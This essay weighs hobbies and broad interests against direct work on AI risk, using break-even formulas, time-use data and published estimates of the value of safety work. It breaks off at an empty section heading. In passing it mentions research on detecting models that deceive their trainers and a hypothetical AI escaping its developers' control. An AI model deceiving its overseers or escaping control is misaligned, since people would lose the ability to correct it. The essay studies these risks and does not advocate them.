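# Broad personal interests or direct work on AI risk: comparing the expected value of an hour

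## The question and where it comes from

People who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI have to decide how much of their time to spend on the problem and how much to spend on hobbies, reading about unrelated subjects and seeing friends. The obvious view is that they should nearly always choose to work on the problem, since little else will matter if the catastrophe happens. Some people who work on the problem disagree. They think that serious hobbies and wide reading make a person more useful, and that a community that loses them gets worse at reducing the risk.

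The disagreement sharpened in the comments on Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Salamon had complained that the people around her had too few serious hobbies. A commenter, steven0461, asked by what causal pathway an hour of thinking about Egyptology, repairing motorcycles or writing fan fiction would be more useful, at the margin, than an hour of thinking about AI risk. An answer had to show that the hobby was the better use of the hour, not just that it had some small benefit.

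AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Direct work is time spent on tasks meant to reduce that chance, such as safety research, policy, advocacy, or running an organisation that does these. The term "direct work" comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, Steven Byrnes (2022) lists the movement's two usual alternatives to direct work, which are "earning to give" (taking a paid job in order to donate) and building "career capital" (getting the degrees and skills for direct work later). Byrnes wants to add a fourth option, a job that leaves enough time and energy to explore whatever seems interesting and important.

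Broad interests are hobbies, study outside one's field and social life that a person does not choose for their effect on AI risk. An interest in motorcycles counts if the person just likes motorcycles. Someone who spends the evenings learning machine learning to get a safety job is building career capital, even if they enjoy it.

Nobody knows how long the horizon is, the period in which a person's work can still affect how advanced AI turns out, but it may be short. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving them on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports with the first estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up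 the Teams Building AI*. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

### Two principles for emergencies

In 2011 Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and for years also recruited people to work on AI risk. She had come to the subject in 2008. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she recalls that the whole field then amounted to perhaps five full-time jobs spread over about twenty people. By 2022 it was much bigger, and various people in it had told her that they had put parts of ordinary life on hold because AI was an emergency. In her essay, she asks which emergencies would justify that.

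Her first principle is that the longer an emergency lasts, the more a person's life should look like normal life. Someone can get more done on a narrow task by skipping sleep, meals, exercise or leisure, by running up credit card debt, or by calling in favours from friends. Salamon describes all of this as borrowing from the future. Skipping a night's sleep may be sensible with five hours to go, but with a year to go it probably reduces how much the person gets done over the year. Other resources run down over different periods, but the same principle applies to them.

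The second principle concerns how well you understand the problem. If you will certainly lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it can make sense to work over-long hours at a job that dulls your mind. You give up general capacities, such as health, skill, knowledge, judgement and relationships, that are useful for many tasks, but you know exactly what the money will do. Without an accurate picture of how to fix a problem, you might give up those capacities for a plan that turns out to be worthless, and then lack them when a better plan comes along. Salamon concludes that in a badly understood emergency people should mostly keep their general capacities, even if the problem is very important and time is short.

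A long stretch of self-sacrifice therefore makes sense only if the emergency is short and the remedy is known. In 2022 it was unclear whether AI risk met the first condition. Salamon would not have been too surprised if the period of highest risk was only a couple of years off, or more than thirty. She thought AI risk plainly failed the second condition, because most of the people burning themselves out on some particular path might, for all she knew, contribute at least as much by building general capacities, even over five years. She also wrote that her conclusion depended more on how poorly people understood the problem than on any view about dates, so faster AI progress narrows the cases where it holds but does not by itself refute it. In an exchange with Buck Shlegeris about 60-hour weeks, she granted that long hours would probably produce more if everything depended on one known engineering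 project with a year or two to run.

Salamon still wants people to follow advances in AI and to do the obvious safety experiments where they know what those are. She also lists things she would like the community to have as AI approaches. These include engineering practice and skill in machine learning, but also things much further from AI work, such as trust in one another's words, deep scientific knowledge outside AI, the ability to form close friendships, and practice at finishing projects of any kind, including films, books and buildings.

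The argument has a gap, though. The second principle is a warning against betting everything on one plan when nobody knows which plan works, but steven0461's comparison was with an hour of *thinking about AI risk*, not an hour of working on a plan. Thinking about a problem is the usual way to get a better map of it. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, drew roughly that lesson from the essay, saying that if you face an emergency, don't know what to do and have little time, you may have to get better at philosophy, because it can open up new ways to influence the outcome. That supports thinking broadly about the problem, but not spending the hour on the motorcycle.

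Ben Pace disputed a different premise, Salamon's assumption that people who feel free spend much of their time on things that build capacities, such as interesting books, new crafts and friendships. Pace replied that much of daily life, such as texting and watching YouTube, makes people happy for the moment or raises their standing with their friends. On his view, people spend most of their time on these activities and only a little on building capacities, whether general or narrow. Someone who gives up these activities for direct work then loses little that would have helped later. Pace is surely right about some hours, so the case for broad interests has to be a case for particular uses of free time. The case for free time as such is probably weaker.

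### The hope of 2008 and the reports of lost hobbies

Salamon's earlier hopes for AI safety prompted the challenge. She wrote in the comments that around 2008 she and some others had tried to work out what they could hope to see if they got many people involved in the field. By 2022 the money available had reached her highest hopes, and the number of people who cared had reached a level she had earlier thought of as pretty good. She had also hoped that these people would be "broad and varied", and that they would make films, try different kinds of science and engineering, and learn about the world at large, while watching for clues about AI and standing ready to act when a hopeful possibility came up. That had gone less well, and she wanted to know why.

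The commenter steven0461 answered that people fail to be interesting in these ways because they think the costs outweigh the benefits. The commenter argued that anyone who wants to change their minds should help them build a better causal model of the costs and benefits, and then compare the two, and did not understand why Salamon had not put this at the top of her list.

She had a different explanation, that people had "an acquired inability to enter certain modes". A number of them had told her that they lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety work. Many also said that they could no longer enjoy doing nothing in particular with friends, and that setting days aside for it did not help. If she is right, taking an hour off work does not guarantee an hour of real leisure, and the people who have gone longest without a hobby may get the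 least out of their first few hours of one.

Howie Lempel, who found the essay useful and did not doubt that the problem exists, asked roughly how common it is. Salamon could easily recall five people who had told her unprompted that they had it. She suspected, partly by guesswork, that about twenty more did. Some of these had spoken of trouble with hobbies and of feeling haunted by the thought of wasting time, but had not themselves linked this to their work. Others had agreed after she described the pattern. She warned that her own suggestion might have primed some of them. She thought that two of the five, and perhaps a quarter of the twenty, had a better chance than most of reducing AI risk.

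Five clear cases are enough to show that this happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people Salamon would have heard from if it had happened to them. She knew a great many people. *What's going on at CFAR?* puts total attendance at the organisation's longer programmes at about 1,900, with some people counted more than once. The cause is also uncertain. A commenter, Laura B, pointed out that this group is prone to depression anyway, and wondered whether they would have run themselves down in any other line of work. Salamon answered that she had gone through it herself "for many long years" after she began to worry about AI, and agreed that somebody should try to get a detailed picture of the causes.

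In her later account of CFAR, she writes that she was frightened about AI all the time, and so rated workshop guests mainly by whether they might do good safety work, give money or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take an interest in people who could make or research things that her circle could not. Because she helped set the tone, her sense of emergency also narrowed the community around the workshops.

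### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Vladimir Nesov wrote the only reply to steven0461 in the thread, but did not supply a pathway. Nesov distinguished the values of a single human life from those of a civilisation, arguing that civilisation as a whole has to stay alert to the danger, while individual people may properly live more as they like. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't answer steven0461's question. This slip is common because people who defend hobbies may be defending any of three claims.

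The first claim is that broad interests have some value for AI safety. The second is that, at the margin, they have more than direct work does. The third is that they are worth having regardless of their effect on safety. Another commenter in the thread offers a formula that helps separate these claims. It expresses the value of everything a person cares about as *aA* + *bB*, where *A* is how well things go after the arrival of superintelligence, *B* is how well they go before it, and *a* and *b* are the weights the person gives to each. If the first claim is true, an hour of Egyptology raises *A* a little. If the second is true, it raises *A* by more than an hour of direct work would. The third requires only that the hour raises *B* and that *b* is not zero.

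The main question is whether the second claim is true. Hardly anyone would deny the first, and the third depends on what a person values, which facts about AI research can't settle. Only the second implies that someone who cares about nothing except AI safety should still spend the hour on a personal interest instead of direct work.

It is also the hardest to support. If a researcher gets a good idea from a book on ancient Egypt, that supports the first claim. To support the second, we would need to know the hour's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the same figure for an hour of direct work. Most hours of either kind have no detectable effect, so we have to compare their expected values, which we get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. We also have to compare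 marginal hours, meaning one more hour given the hours already spent. For someone who has worked fifty-five hours this week, the choice is between a fifty-sixth hour of work and perhaps a first hour with the motorcycle. Even if direct work is far more valuable on average, that extra hour of it could be worth less than the hour with the motorcycle.

The answer can therefore differ between people who agree on the facts about AI. Rob Bensinger, who admired the essay, replied that many people would benefit more from hearing the opposite, that they ask too little of themselves.

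Salamon doubts the whole exercise. She told Bensinger that weighing one hour against another works well when we have a good map of the situation, and much less well when we don't. A hobby taken up because it will help with AI risk has become one more task, and she found it hard to break that habit by planning to. In 2025 she went further, writing in *What's going on at CFAR?* that people probably contribute more to the long run if they let themselves have deep local interests and loyalties, without always looking for the act with the highest impact. This may be true, but it does not answer the challenge. A calculation can be correct even if it is bad for people to keep it in mind during their free time. The claim that people "contribute more" is also a claim about results, so it still needs a pathway from those interests to the long run.

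A hobby might be valuable in five ways. The most obvious is rest, which leaves a person better able to work afterwards or keeps them from giving up altogether. The subject hardly matters for rest, so motorcycles will do as well as Egyptology. It matters a good deal for the second, ideas, where knowledge from elsewhere suggests something that a specialist would have missed. Here breadth, how widely a person's knowledge is spread over subjects, competes with depth, how much they have done in one.

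Free time might also improve people's choice of work. Slack, meaning time, energy and attention not committed to any task, gives people a chance to notice that their project is pointless or that it raises the risk it was meant to lower. Elias Schmied's *a simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) makes this case on two grounds. The harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it, and in AI safety it is often unclear whether work helps or harms. A fourth pathway is through contacts, the friends outside the field who know things that its members don't or can give them access to opportunities.

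The last is motivation. Salamon fears that people who set aside their deepest personal goals for the sake of AI risk damage their ability to care about anything, including AI risk. Around 2016 she put off having a child, partly because she expected advanced AI soon. By her own account, she eventually slid into a "bleached out depression" in which it was easier to go through the motions of trying than to mean it. She had checked the decision beforehand with the people around her who seemed most likely to spot a mistake, and most thought it was sound.

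## Comparing one hour with another

The comparison that the commenter steven0461 wanted is simplest when a hobby helps AI safety only by making a person better at their job, perhaps because they come back rested. The value of their direct work in a week is then the number of hours they work multiplied by the value of each hour. Moving an hour to the hobby reduces the hours worked but may make each remaining hour more valuable. The hobby is the better use of that hour if the total value of the week's work increases.

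### The break-even gain

Call the weekly hours of direct work *D* and the value of each hour *v*, so that the week is worth *D* × *v*. When the person moves one hour to the hobby, *D* − 1 hours of work remain. If the hobby makes each of them more valuable by a proportion *g*, the week is now worth (*D* − 1) × *v* × (1 + *g*). The person breaks even when

(*D* − 1)(1 + *g*) = *D*, which gives *g* = 1/(*D* − 1).

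Someone who does 20 hours of direct work a week and gives up one of them for a personal interest needs to be 5.3% more productive in the other 19 to make up for it. The required gain falls to 2.3% at 45 hours and 1.7% at 60, because a longer week spreads the loss over more remaining hours. At 45 hours, the person has to get about 80 seconds' worth of extra work out of each of the other 44.

The result doesn't depend on *v*, the value of an hour, so the person can use it without knowing how much their work lowers AI risk. They still need to know that it lowers the risk, because a hobby that makes someone better at harmful work does harm.

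A hobby could also help through a single idea or introduction, without improving any other hour. We then compare the lost hour with the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a really good idea is worth 500 ordinary hours of direct work. The hobby breaks even if each hour of it has a one in 500 chance of producing such an idea. Someone with one hobby hour a week would need one such idea about every ten years to break even. Hardly anyone could tell from experience whether their hobby meets that rate, even though it seems low.

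### Average hours and last hours

The comparison so far assumes that every hour of work has the same value, which is rarely true. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* says that each additional contribution to a cause normally has less impact than the one before, and the same is usually true of the hours in a person's week. People who plan well do important tasks first and leave routine email for the end, when they are also more tired.

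If the last hour is worth a fraction *m* of the average hour, giving it up leaves work worth *D* − *m* average hours, and the break-even gain becomes *m*/(*D* − *m*). When *m* is 1, this is the same formula as before.

| Direct work per week | Last hour worth half the average | Last hour worth the average | Last hour worth twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5.3% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| 20 hours | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
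| 45 hours | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 60 hours | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

With a 45-hour week and a last hour worth half the average, a hobby that takes one hour has to improve the remaining work by about 1.1%, or roughly 40 seconds in each hour, to make up for the lost work. Many hobbies could plausibly do that, but nobody can detect a 1.1% change by watching their own work. A person who feels no more productive after an evening with the motorcycle has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the evening made up for the lost work.

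The last hour of work can even have negative value. A commenter on Salamon's essay, james.lucassen, described often working late to get more done that day, although it would obviously hurt the next day's work. If a late hour reduces tomorrow's output by more than it adds tonight, the person should stop whether or not they have a hobby to go to. Estimating how often this happens requires data on the effects of long hours.

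### The best split

Hobbies have diminishing returns too. Suppose a person has 50 hours a week to divide between direct work and a hobby, and the first hobby hour makes every working hour 5% more valuable than it would be with no hobby. The second adds four percentage points, the third three, the fourth two and the fifth one. Further hours add nothing. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

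| Hobby hours | Hours of direct work | Gain in value per working hour | Value of the week, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 49 | 5% | 51.5 |
| 2 | 48 | 9% | 52.3 |
| 3 | 47 | 12% | 52.6 |
| 4 | 46 | 14% | 52.4 |
| 5 | 45 | 15% | 51.8 |
| 6 | 44 | 15% | 50.6 |
| 7 | 43 | 15% | 49.5 |

This person does best with three hobby hours. A fourth would still make them better at their job, but not by enough to make up for the lost hour of work. The rule behind the table is that the last hour of each activity should be worth the same. If the last hour of the hobby adds more than the last hour of work, the person gains by moving another hour from work to the hobby, and vice versa.

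The claim that hobbies beat direct work is therefore true of the first hour in this example but false of the twentieth. Someone could also easily defend too much leisure. In the table, six hobby hours give a slightly higher total than none, so they could truthfully say that the hobby raises their total, even though the last three hours lower it.

If someone does 60 hours of direct work a week and has no leisure, replacing one work hour with a hobby is worthwhile if it improves the rest of their work by more than 1.7%, or by more than 0.8% if the sixtieth hour is worth half the average. It would be surprising if their first free hour did so little. Someone who does 10 hours of direct work and spends 20 on hobbies would need a twenty-first hobby hour to make their remaining work 11% better, after the first twenty have presumably provided most of the benefit hobbies can. This person has more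 reason to consider the opposite swap. An eleventh hour of work, if it is as good as the others, adds 10% to what they get done, so they come out ahead unless losing the hobby hour makes their work at least 9% worse. Salamon's advice suits the first person, and Rob Bensinger's suspicion that many people ask too little of themselves fits the second.

### Which hour the hobby replaces

The calculation assumes that an hour spent on a hobby would otherwise go to direct work. In practice, it may come from sleep, family or the phone. Ben Pace's objection matters here because he said that most of people's time goes to things that build no capacities of any kind.

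National statistics mostly support Pace. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), full-time workers in the United States had almost exactly four hours of leisure a day in 2025, averaged over the whole week. They spent 1.92 of those hours watching television and 0.47 on games and leisure use of computers, which includes social media. They socialised for about half an hour and read for ten minutes. The best-paid quarter read for only about four minutes more. People who work on AI safety may well differ from the average worker, and the survey's categories are crude. Vehicle repair is a household activity, like cooking and cleaning, so an hour spent fixing the motorcycle wouldn't count as leisure.

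People who work less seem to spend little of the extra time on hobbies. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) compared American states where working hours fell by different amounts between 2003 and 2010. For each lost hour of work, people spent about 18 minutes more on housework, shopping and similar tasks, and about 30 more on leisure, including sleep. Television and sleep accounted for roughly two-thirds of those 30 minutes. Education rose by about three minutes, and hobbies such as arts, collecting and writing by little more than one. Socialising did not rise significantly. Most of these people had not chosen to work less, and some had lost their jobs, but the pattern was very similar among people in work.

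A permanent cut in working hours is closer to what a person chooses when they make room for a hobby. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2011) examines two such cuts. Japan lowered its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1997, and Korea began moving from 44 to 40 in 2004. In both countries, people spent all the freed time on leisure and personal maintenance, such as sleeping and eating, rather than on housework. That is a little more encouraging, but the study counts both watching television and learning a craft as leisure.

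Suppose that a person spends only a tenth of their time off work on the hobby, and that the rest does nothing for their work. If they work a 45-hour week and the last hour is worth half the average, each full hour of the hobby then has to improve their work by about 11%, rather than 1.1%, to make up for the lost work. This assumption is too harsh if some of the remaining time goes to sleep, which may help more than the hobby does. Still, the comparison depends heavily on how much of the time off the person spends on the hobby.

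Pace's big bucket can also help the case for hobbies, because a hobby's hours can come from it. Let *q* be the share of those hours that would otherwise have gone to direct work. The break-even gain is then *qm*/(*D* − *qm*). If a quarter of the time comes from work and the rest from idle scrolling, the person with the 45-hour week needs an improvement of only 0.3% to break even. If all of it comes from scrolling, any improvement is enough, provided the scrolling wasn't just as restful.

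But this reply to steven0461 overlooks that someone who would have spent an hour scrolling might have worked instead. If they could have done useful work in that hour, choosing the hobby still means giving up that work, even if they would have scrolled by default. They lose almost nothing only if the hour was no good for work, as when someone at ten in the evening is too tired to think about AI but can still change a tyre. The argument that hobbies replace idle time is therefore strongest for hours when direct work isn't a real option. It also matters when advising a friend who is certain not to work that evening, since the friend's real alternatives are the motorcycle and the phone.

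### Fixed costs, deadlines and other complications

The formula also treats the hours in a week as interchangeable, which doesn't fit many jobs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, geoffrey points out that people often have to get through meetings, reports or teaching before they reach their real work. If these tasks take 20 hours, doubling the week from 30 hours to 60 quadruples the time for real work, from 10 hours to 40, which may outweigh the loss of focus.

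In a 45-hour week with the same 20 hours of other tasks, 25 hours remain for real work, and the hour for the hobby comes out of those. The break-even gain then rises from 2.3% to 4.2%, assuming the hobby doesn't speed up the meetings and reports. If it speeds them up by the same percentage as the real work, they take up less of the week and the break-even gain drops back to 2.3%. A rested person may well write reports faster, but meetings tend to take just as long. In geoffrey's view, extra hours are most likely to be worth it early in a career, when people are still exploring and are far from the job they want.

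Work also builds skill, which makes later hours more valuable. *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think* gives the example of a trader who earns $100 an hour now and expects to earn $1,000 an hour after 20,000 hours of experience. Each hour of work brings the higher pay an hour closer, so a trader who doesn't discount later income should value an hour today at $1,000. Giving up an hour of work for a hobby then loses $1,000 of value rather than $100. If the hobby improves both learning and earning in the other 44 working hours of the week, a 2.3% gain is still enough to make up for this. If it raises only current earnings, they have to go up by 23%. The $1,000 value also depends on the trader having enough time left to use the skill.

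In some careers, working an hour less could lose someone the whole job if it drops them below the hiring bar. Buck Shlegeris suggested in the comments on Salamon's essay that a fair number of people are good enough for a safety organisation to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He thought trying the 60-hour week might have the highest expected value for them, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field for good.

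Salamon replied that narrowly missing out on a job loses less value than it seems to. A person who only just gets the job contributes the difference between their work and that of the next candidate. If the organisation would otherwise have left the post empty, its managers, who are often in short supply, would have had more time for everyone else. The person who misses out can also still be useful elsewhere. She is right that the loss is smaller than the value of a whole career, but it could still be far larger than the value of an average hour, particularly if the next candidate is much worse.

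An hour in the week before a deadline may be worth several ordinary hours, and the motorcycle can wait until the quiet week afterwards. Salamon has no objection to brief sprints, but they become a problem when people keep postponing the end. In 2009 she told herself that she could cut corners because she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, after which she would be a negligible part of the field. Thirteen years later she still thought that her share of the effort was not negligible.

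Other hours cannot be moved between personal interests and direct work. Yitz, another commenter, practises Orthodox Judaism and does not go online or write anything down on the Sabbath. Reading a paperback on a Saturday therefore takes very little time from Yitz's direct work, and one such book had just led Yitz to a possibly important problem that few people were working on. Employment contracts can also fix people's hours, because an employer may not let them work a little less or may have no use for an extra hour. Some hobbies need long blocks of time. Rebuilding an engine in one hour a week is impractical, so the choice may be between a whole free Saturday and none.

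People also differ in how quickly their work gets worse as they put in more hours. *How much can you get done* describes its writer settling on about four hours of work a day, "somewhat of a sweet spot", while allowing that others may manage six. Shlegeris had in mind people who can keep up 60 hours a week. A fifth hour in a day may be nearly worthless for someone who does best with four, but as good as the first hour for someone who can sustain 60 a week, so advice based on an average of the two would be bad for both.

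### Calculating with a poor map

Salamon distrusts this way of reasoning. Bensinger wanted her essay to aim for the right balance between AI risk and the rest of life, and she answered that she wasn't looking for a balance point. Except in short, well-understood crises, she wanted to rely on something that comes before explicit reasoning, though she admitted she could not describe it well. She thought leisure gets its power from this, and that this is how a hobby can show someone a new bit of the universe.

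Salamon made the worry more concrete in her long reply to Shlegeris. A friend had complained to her about the conversation at a first gathering of prominent effective altruists. People asked which of thirty organisations one worked for and then discussed the details of its plan, although everyone agreed that each had at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Those chances add up to at most 3%. Someone at one of these organisations could carefully work out what their next hour would add to its plan and never think about the other 97%. Salamon also feared that when people talk about one another as labour, and about how much more some are worth than others, they become afraid and stop sharing what they really think.

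A poor map matters less if the hobby is supposed to help through rest. The value of an hour of direct work then drops out of the formula, so the person doesn't need to estimate how much their project reduces AI risk. They only need to know that it does reduce the risk, and roughly how their own work changes when they take time off. Salamon's doubt therefore has little force in this case, unless it is unclear whether the project reduces or increases the risk.

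It applies much more strongly to ideas, friendships and changes of project. To compare an hour of Egyptology with an hour of safety research on these, we need to know how many ordinary hours of work a new idea is worth, and the figure of 500 used above was made up. Someone else could choose 50 or 50,000 and reach the opposite conclusion. We can use arithmetic to find which numbers the answer depends on, but the answer will be unreliable if we don't know them.

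Ignorance about which plans will work doesn't by itself favour the hobby, because it leaves the value of both direct work and knowing about Egypt uncertain. Salamon's argument for hobbies also depends on her claim that general capacities are the safer bet. She may be right, but this is a claim about expected value, and people can dispute it and look for evidence. She seems to accept this when she tells Bensinger that we can be empirical about which actions and mindsets add to people's long-term abilities.

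Her objection applies most strongly to making this comparison every evening. Someone who weighs each hour with friends against an hour of work will probably enjoy that time less, and so lose some of the benefit they were trying to measure. They can avoid much of this by deciding once how much time to keep free, say two evenings and a Sunday, and not recalculating until they have a reason to change the plan. That won't help the people Salamon describes who set whole days aside and still couldn't enjoy them.

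## How direct work reduces AI risk

An hour of direct work lowers AI risk only if several things all happen. The work must produce a result, such as a finding, a tool or a draft law. Someone with influence over AI must use that result, and their use of it must change a system or a decision. The risk must then fall by more than it would have without that hour of work.

Because every step has to succeed, we multiply their chances. For example, a research project might have a 50% chance of producing a usable result. A usable result might have a 20% chance of being adopted by an AI company, and an adopted one a 30% chance of making a dangerous system safer. There might also be a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the same work in time. With these illustrative numbers, the project has a 1.5% chance of making a difference, so a field can be useful even if most of its projects achieve nothing.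 The same increase in probability also helps most at the least likely step. Raising the chance of adoption from 20% to 30% makes the project 50% more valuable, while raising the chance of a usable result from 50% to 60% adds only 20%.

### Where technical research gets stuck

Much technical work aims to detect misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *What would actually reduce AI risk* (Todd, 2026) lists better tests for misalignment, and getting companies to use them, among eleven priorities.

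A researcher at a small non-profit might spend six months developing a test for whether a model deceives the people who train it. The test reduces risk only if it catches deception that existing tests miss and works on models the researcher has never seen. A company's staff then have to run it on a new model before release and, if the model fails, retrain it, restrict it or hold it back, perhaps while a competitor is about to release something similar. The test also has to change what the company would have done anyway. If the company's own team would have finished an equally good test two months later, the researcher's work counts only for what the company builds or releases in those two months.

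Safety research probably fails to reduce risk most often at the point where an AI company would have to build it into a product. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that research and implementation are separate jobs at the leading AI companies. People in research roles try out ideas, while people in implementation roles build them into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can study implementation outside the companies, which mostly fill these roles with their own engineers. An outside researcher can therefore do excellent work but have no part in the implementation that determines whether it reduces risk.

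### Where policy work gets stuck

Todd also suggests regulations that would require AI companies to report certain capabilities, such as how much AI research their systems can do on their own. An analyst working on this has to specify in a draft which capabilities count and how an inspector could check them. A legislator's office or a government agency then has to take up the draft and get it enacted. After that, a report has to reach someone who acts on it, for instance by making a company delay a model. The analyst's counterfactual effect may still be small if a rule nearly as good would have passed anyway.

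The usual weak point in policy work is getting a drafted proposal to the right people in government. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. Its interviewees thought that people learn much of this only by working in government. The evidence is thinner than for technical work because MATS Research held fewer interviews about policy, but it is plausible that officials ignore clever proposals sent to the wrong office.

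Timing also matters more in policy. Todd thinks a significant international slow-down of AI looks unlikely for now, but that a sudden event, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, could change governments' minds. They would then need a way to verify that everyone was complying with a slow-down, which would be hard to develop during a crisis. An hour spent on verification today may therefore have no effect for years and then a large one, or no effect at all if no such event occurs.

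In both fields, the last step, when people use a result, can also raise the risk. Todd writes that every intervention on the list "could easily make things worse".

### The average hour

As a rough calculation, suppose 2,000 people each work on AI risk for 2,000 hours a year for ten years, or 40 million hours in total, and together cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The average hour then cuts it by 2.5 in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, each hour saves two lives in expectation.

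Estimates of the number of people working to reduce AI risk have risen quickly. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, put it at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical work and 500 in other work, at 113 organisations. A count of organisations misses people who do safety research in universities or at companies with a different main business. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) reports figures of around 2,000, heard in several separate conversations. Todd says only that the number is in the thousands, compared with more than 100,000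 people working to speed AI up.

The best current estimate is therefore still about 2,000, though the true number could well be higher. If the work still cuts the risk by one percentage point in total, the average changes with that number as follows.

| People in the field | Hours in ten years | Cut in risk per hour | Expected lives per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 22 million | 4.5 in ten billion | 3.6 |
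| 2,000 | 40 million | 2.5 in ten billion | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 100 million | 1 in ten billion | 0.8 |

This estimate depends much less on the field's size than on the assumed one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. If the true reduction is a hundredth of that, direct work saves an average of one expected life per 50 hours.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For about 340 million Americans, this comes to $34 trillion. If the 40 million hours of work averted that risk, each hour would be worth $850,000. If they had a hundredth of that effect, an hour would still be worth $8,500 to Americans alone.

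### Published estimates

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* calculates the value of an hour of work under different assumptions. Saving one life takes a year of work in the low case and five minutes in the middle case, a difference of a factor of about 25,000.

Most of that gap comes from different guesses about how well the research works. The low case assumes the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, while the middle case assumes a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, an expected reduction 250 times as large. The low case also assumes four times as many researchers (10,000 rather than 2,500) and spreads their work over 20 years instead of five. The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about when extinction would happen, how long people would otherwise live and how fast the population grows. The writer calls the error bars gigantic and offers the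 result only as a ballpark figure.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* gives a more elaborate estimate. Its writer, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between a safety career and earning money to donate. The student assumed that there was a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and that each doubling of the total research done would cut that risk by 5% of its level. The student also assumed that a new researcher would have 3.6 working years before advanced AI arrived and would at first produce 0.3 times as much as the average researcher. Only 30% of their contribution would be additional, because someone else would have supplied the rest. The student put the number of lives at stake at about 90 billion, most of them people not yet born, after allowing for other ways humanity might die out.

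The new researcher was estimated to do as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. The whole career is worth $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. That is about one life for every two hours of work, or one for every 24 hours if we count only people alive today.

This estimate has serious problems. The student attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 figure was 25%. Using 25% would raise the value about 33-fold. However, the student's listed inputs multiply to only roughly half of the $13.6 million. The 5% per doubling is based on a forum commenter's suggestion. The student has since warned that other numbers are probably wrong too and now endorses the post only as an illustration of where sceptical assumptions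 lead. An earlier attempt, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), reached higher values, partly because it counted many more future people.

These figures show that an hour of direct work could be worth a great deal even under quite pessimistic assumptions. They aren't enough to decide whether to spend this evening on AI safety or on a motorcycle, and the break-even test for a restful hobby doesn't depend on them.

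### Why one more hour may be worth less

The average covers all the work the field has done, including the early work that may have mattered most. Under the student's doubling rule, going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 7,500 to 15,000. If the field has done 15,000 researcher-years and we start counting at 100, it has gone through about seven doublings, and the next researcher-year is worth only about a fifth of the average one. The next hour is then worth 0.4 expected lives, compared with two for the average hour.

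Replaceability can lower the figure further, a point Salamon raised in her reply to Buck Shlegeris about people who narrowly miss out on a job. The student's 30% is a guess at how much a new researcher adds after allowing for this. The student supports it by noting that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who find work in the field grows only 1.25-fold. But these figures could just as well mean that more people are competing for each job, which would make any one applicant easier to replace.

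But replaceability matters much more for choosing a career than for deciding how to spend an evening. When a researcher who already has the job goes home to repair a motorcycle, nobody else is hired to work that evening, so the 30% does not apply to that hour. The chance that another group will soon reach the same result does apply, because the extra hour would then only make the result arrive a little earlier.

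The supply of managers is another limit. The people MATS Research interviewed said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers, and that organisations turn promising people away for this reason even when they have money. An extra hour of work by a junior researcher can use up some of this scarce supervision time. If it produces an experiment that a senior colleague has to check and then discard, the field may be worse off than if the junior had spent the hour on a personal interest.

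The room for further contributions also depends on the topic. Todd says that only tens of people worldwide work on the questions that would follow if advanced AI arrived without a disaster, such as how to treat digital minds or who should govern expansion into space. An hour on a question that almost nobody has studied is more likely to produce something new than an hour on one that hundreds of people work on. That makes it more valuable if the questions matter equally and somebody would use the answer.

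### Why it may be worth more

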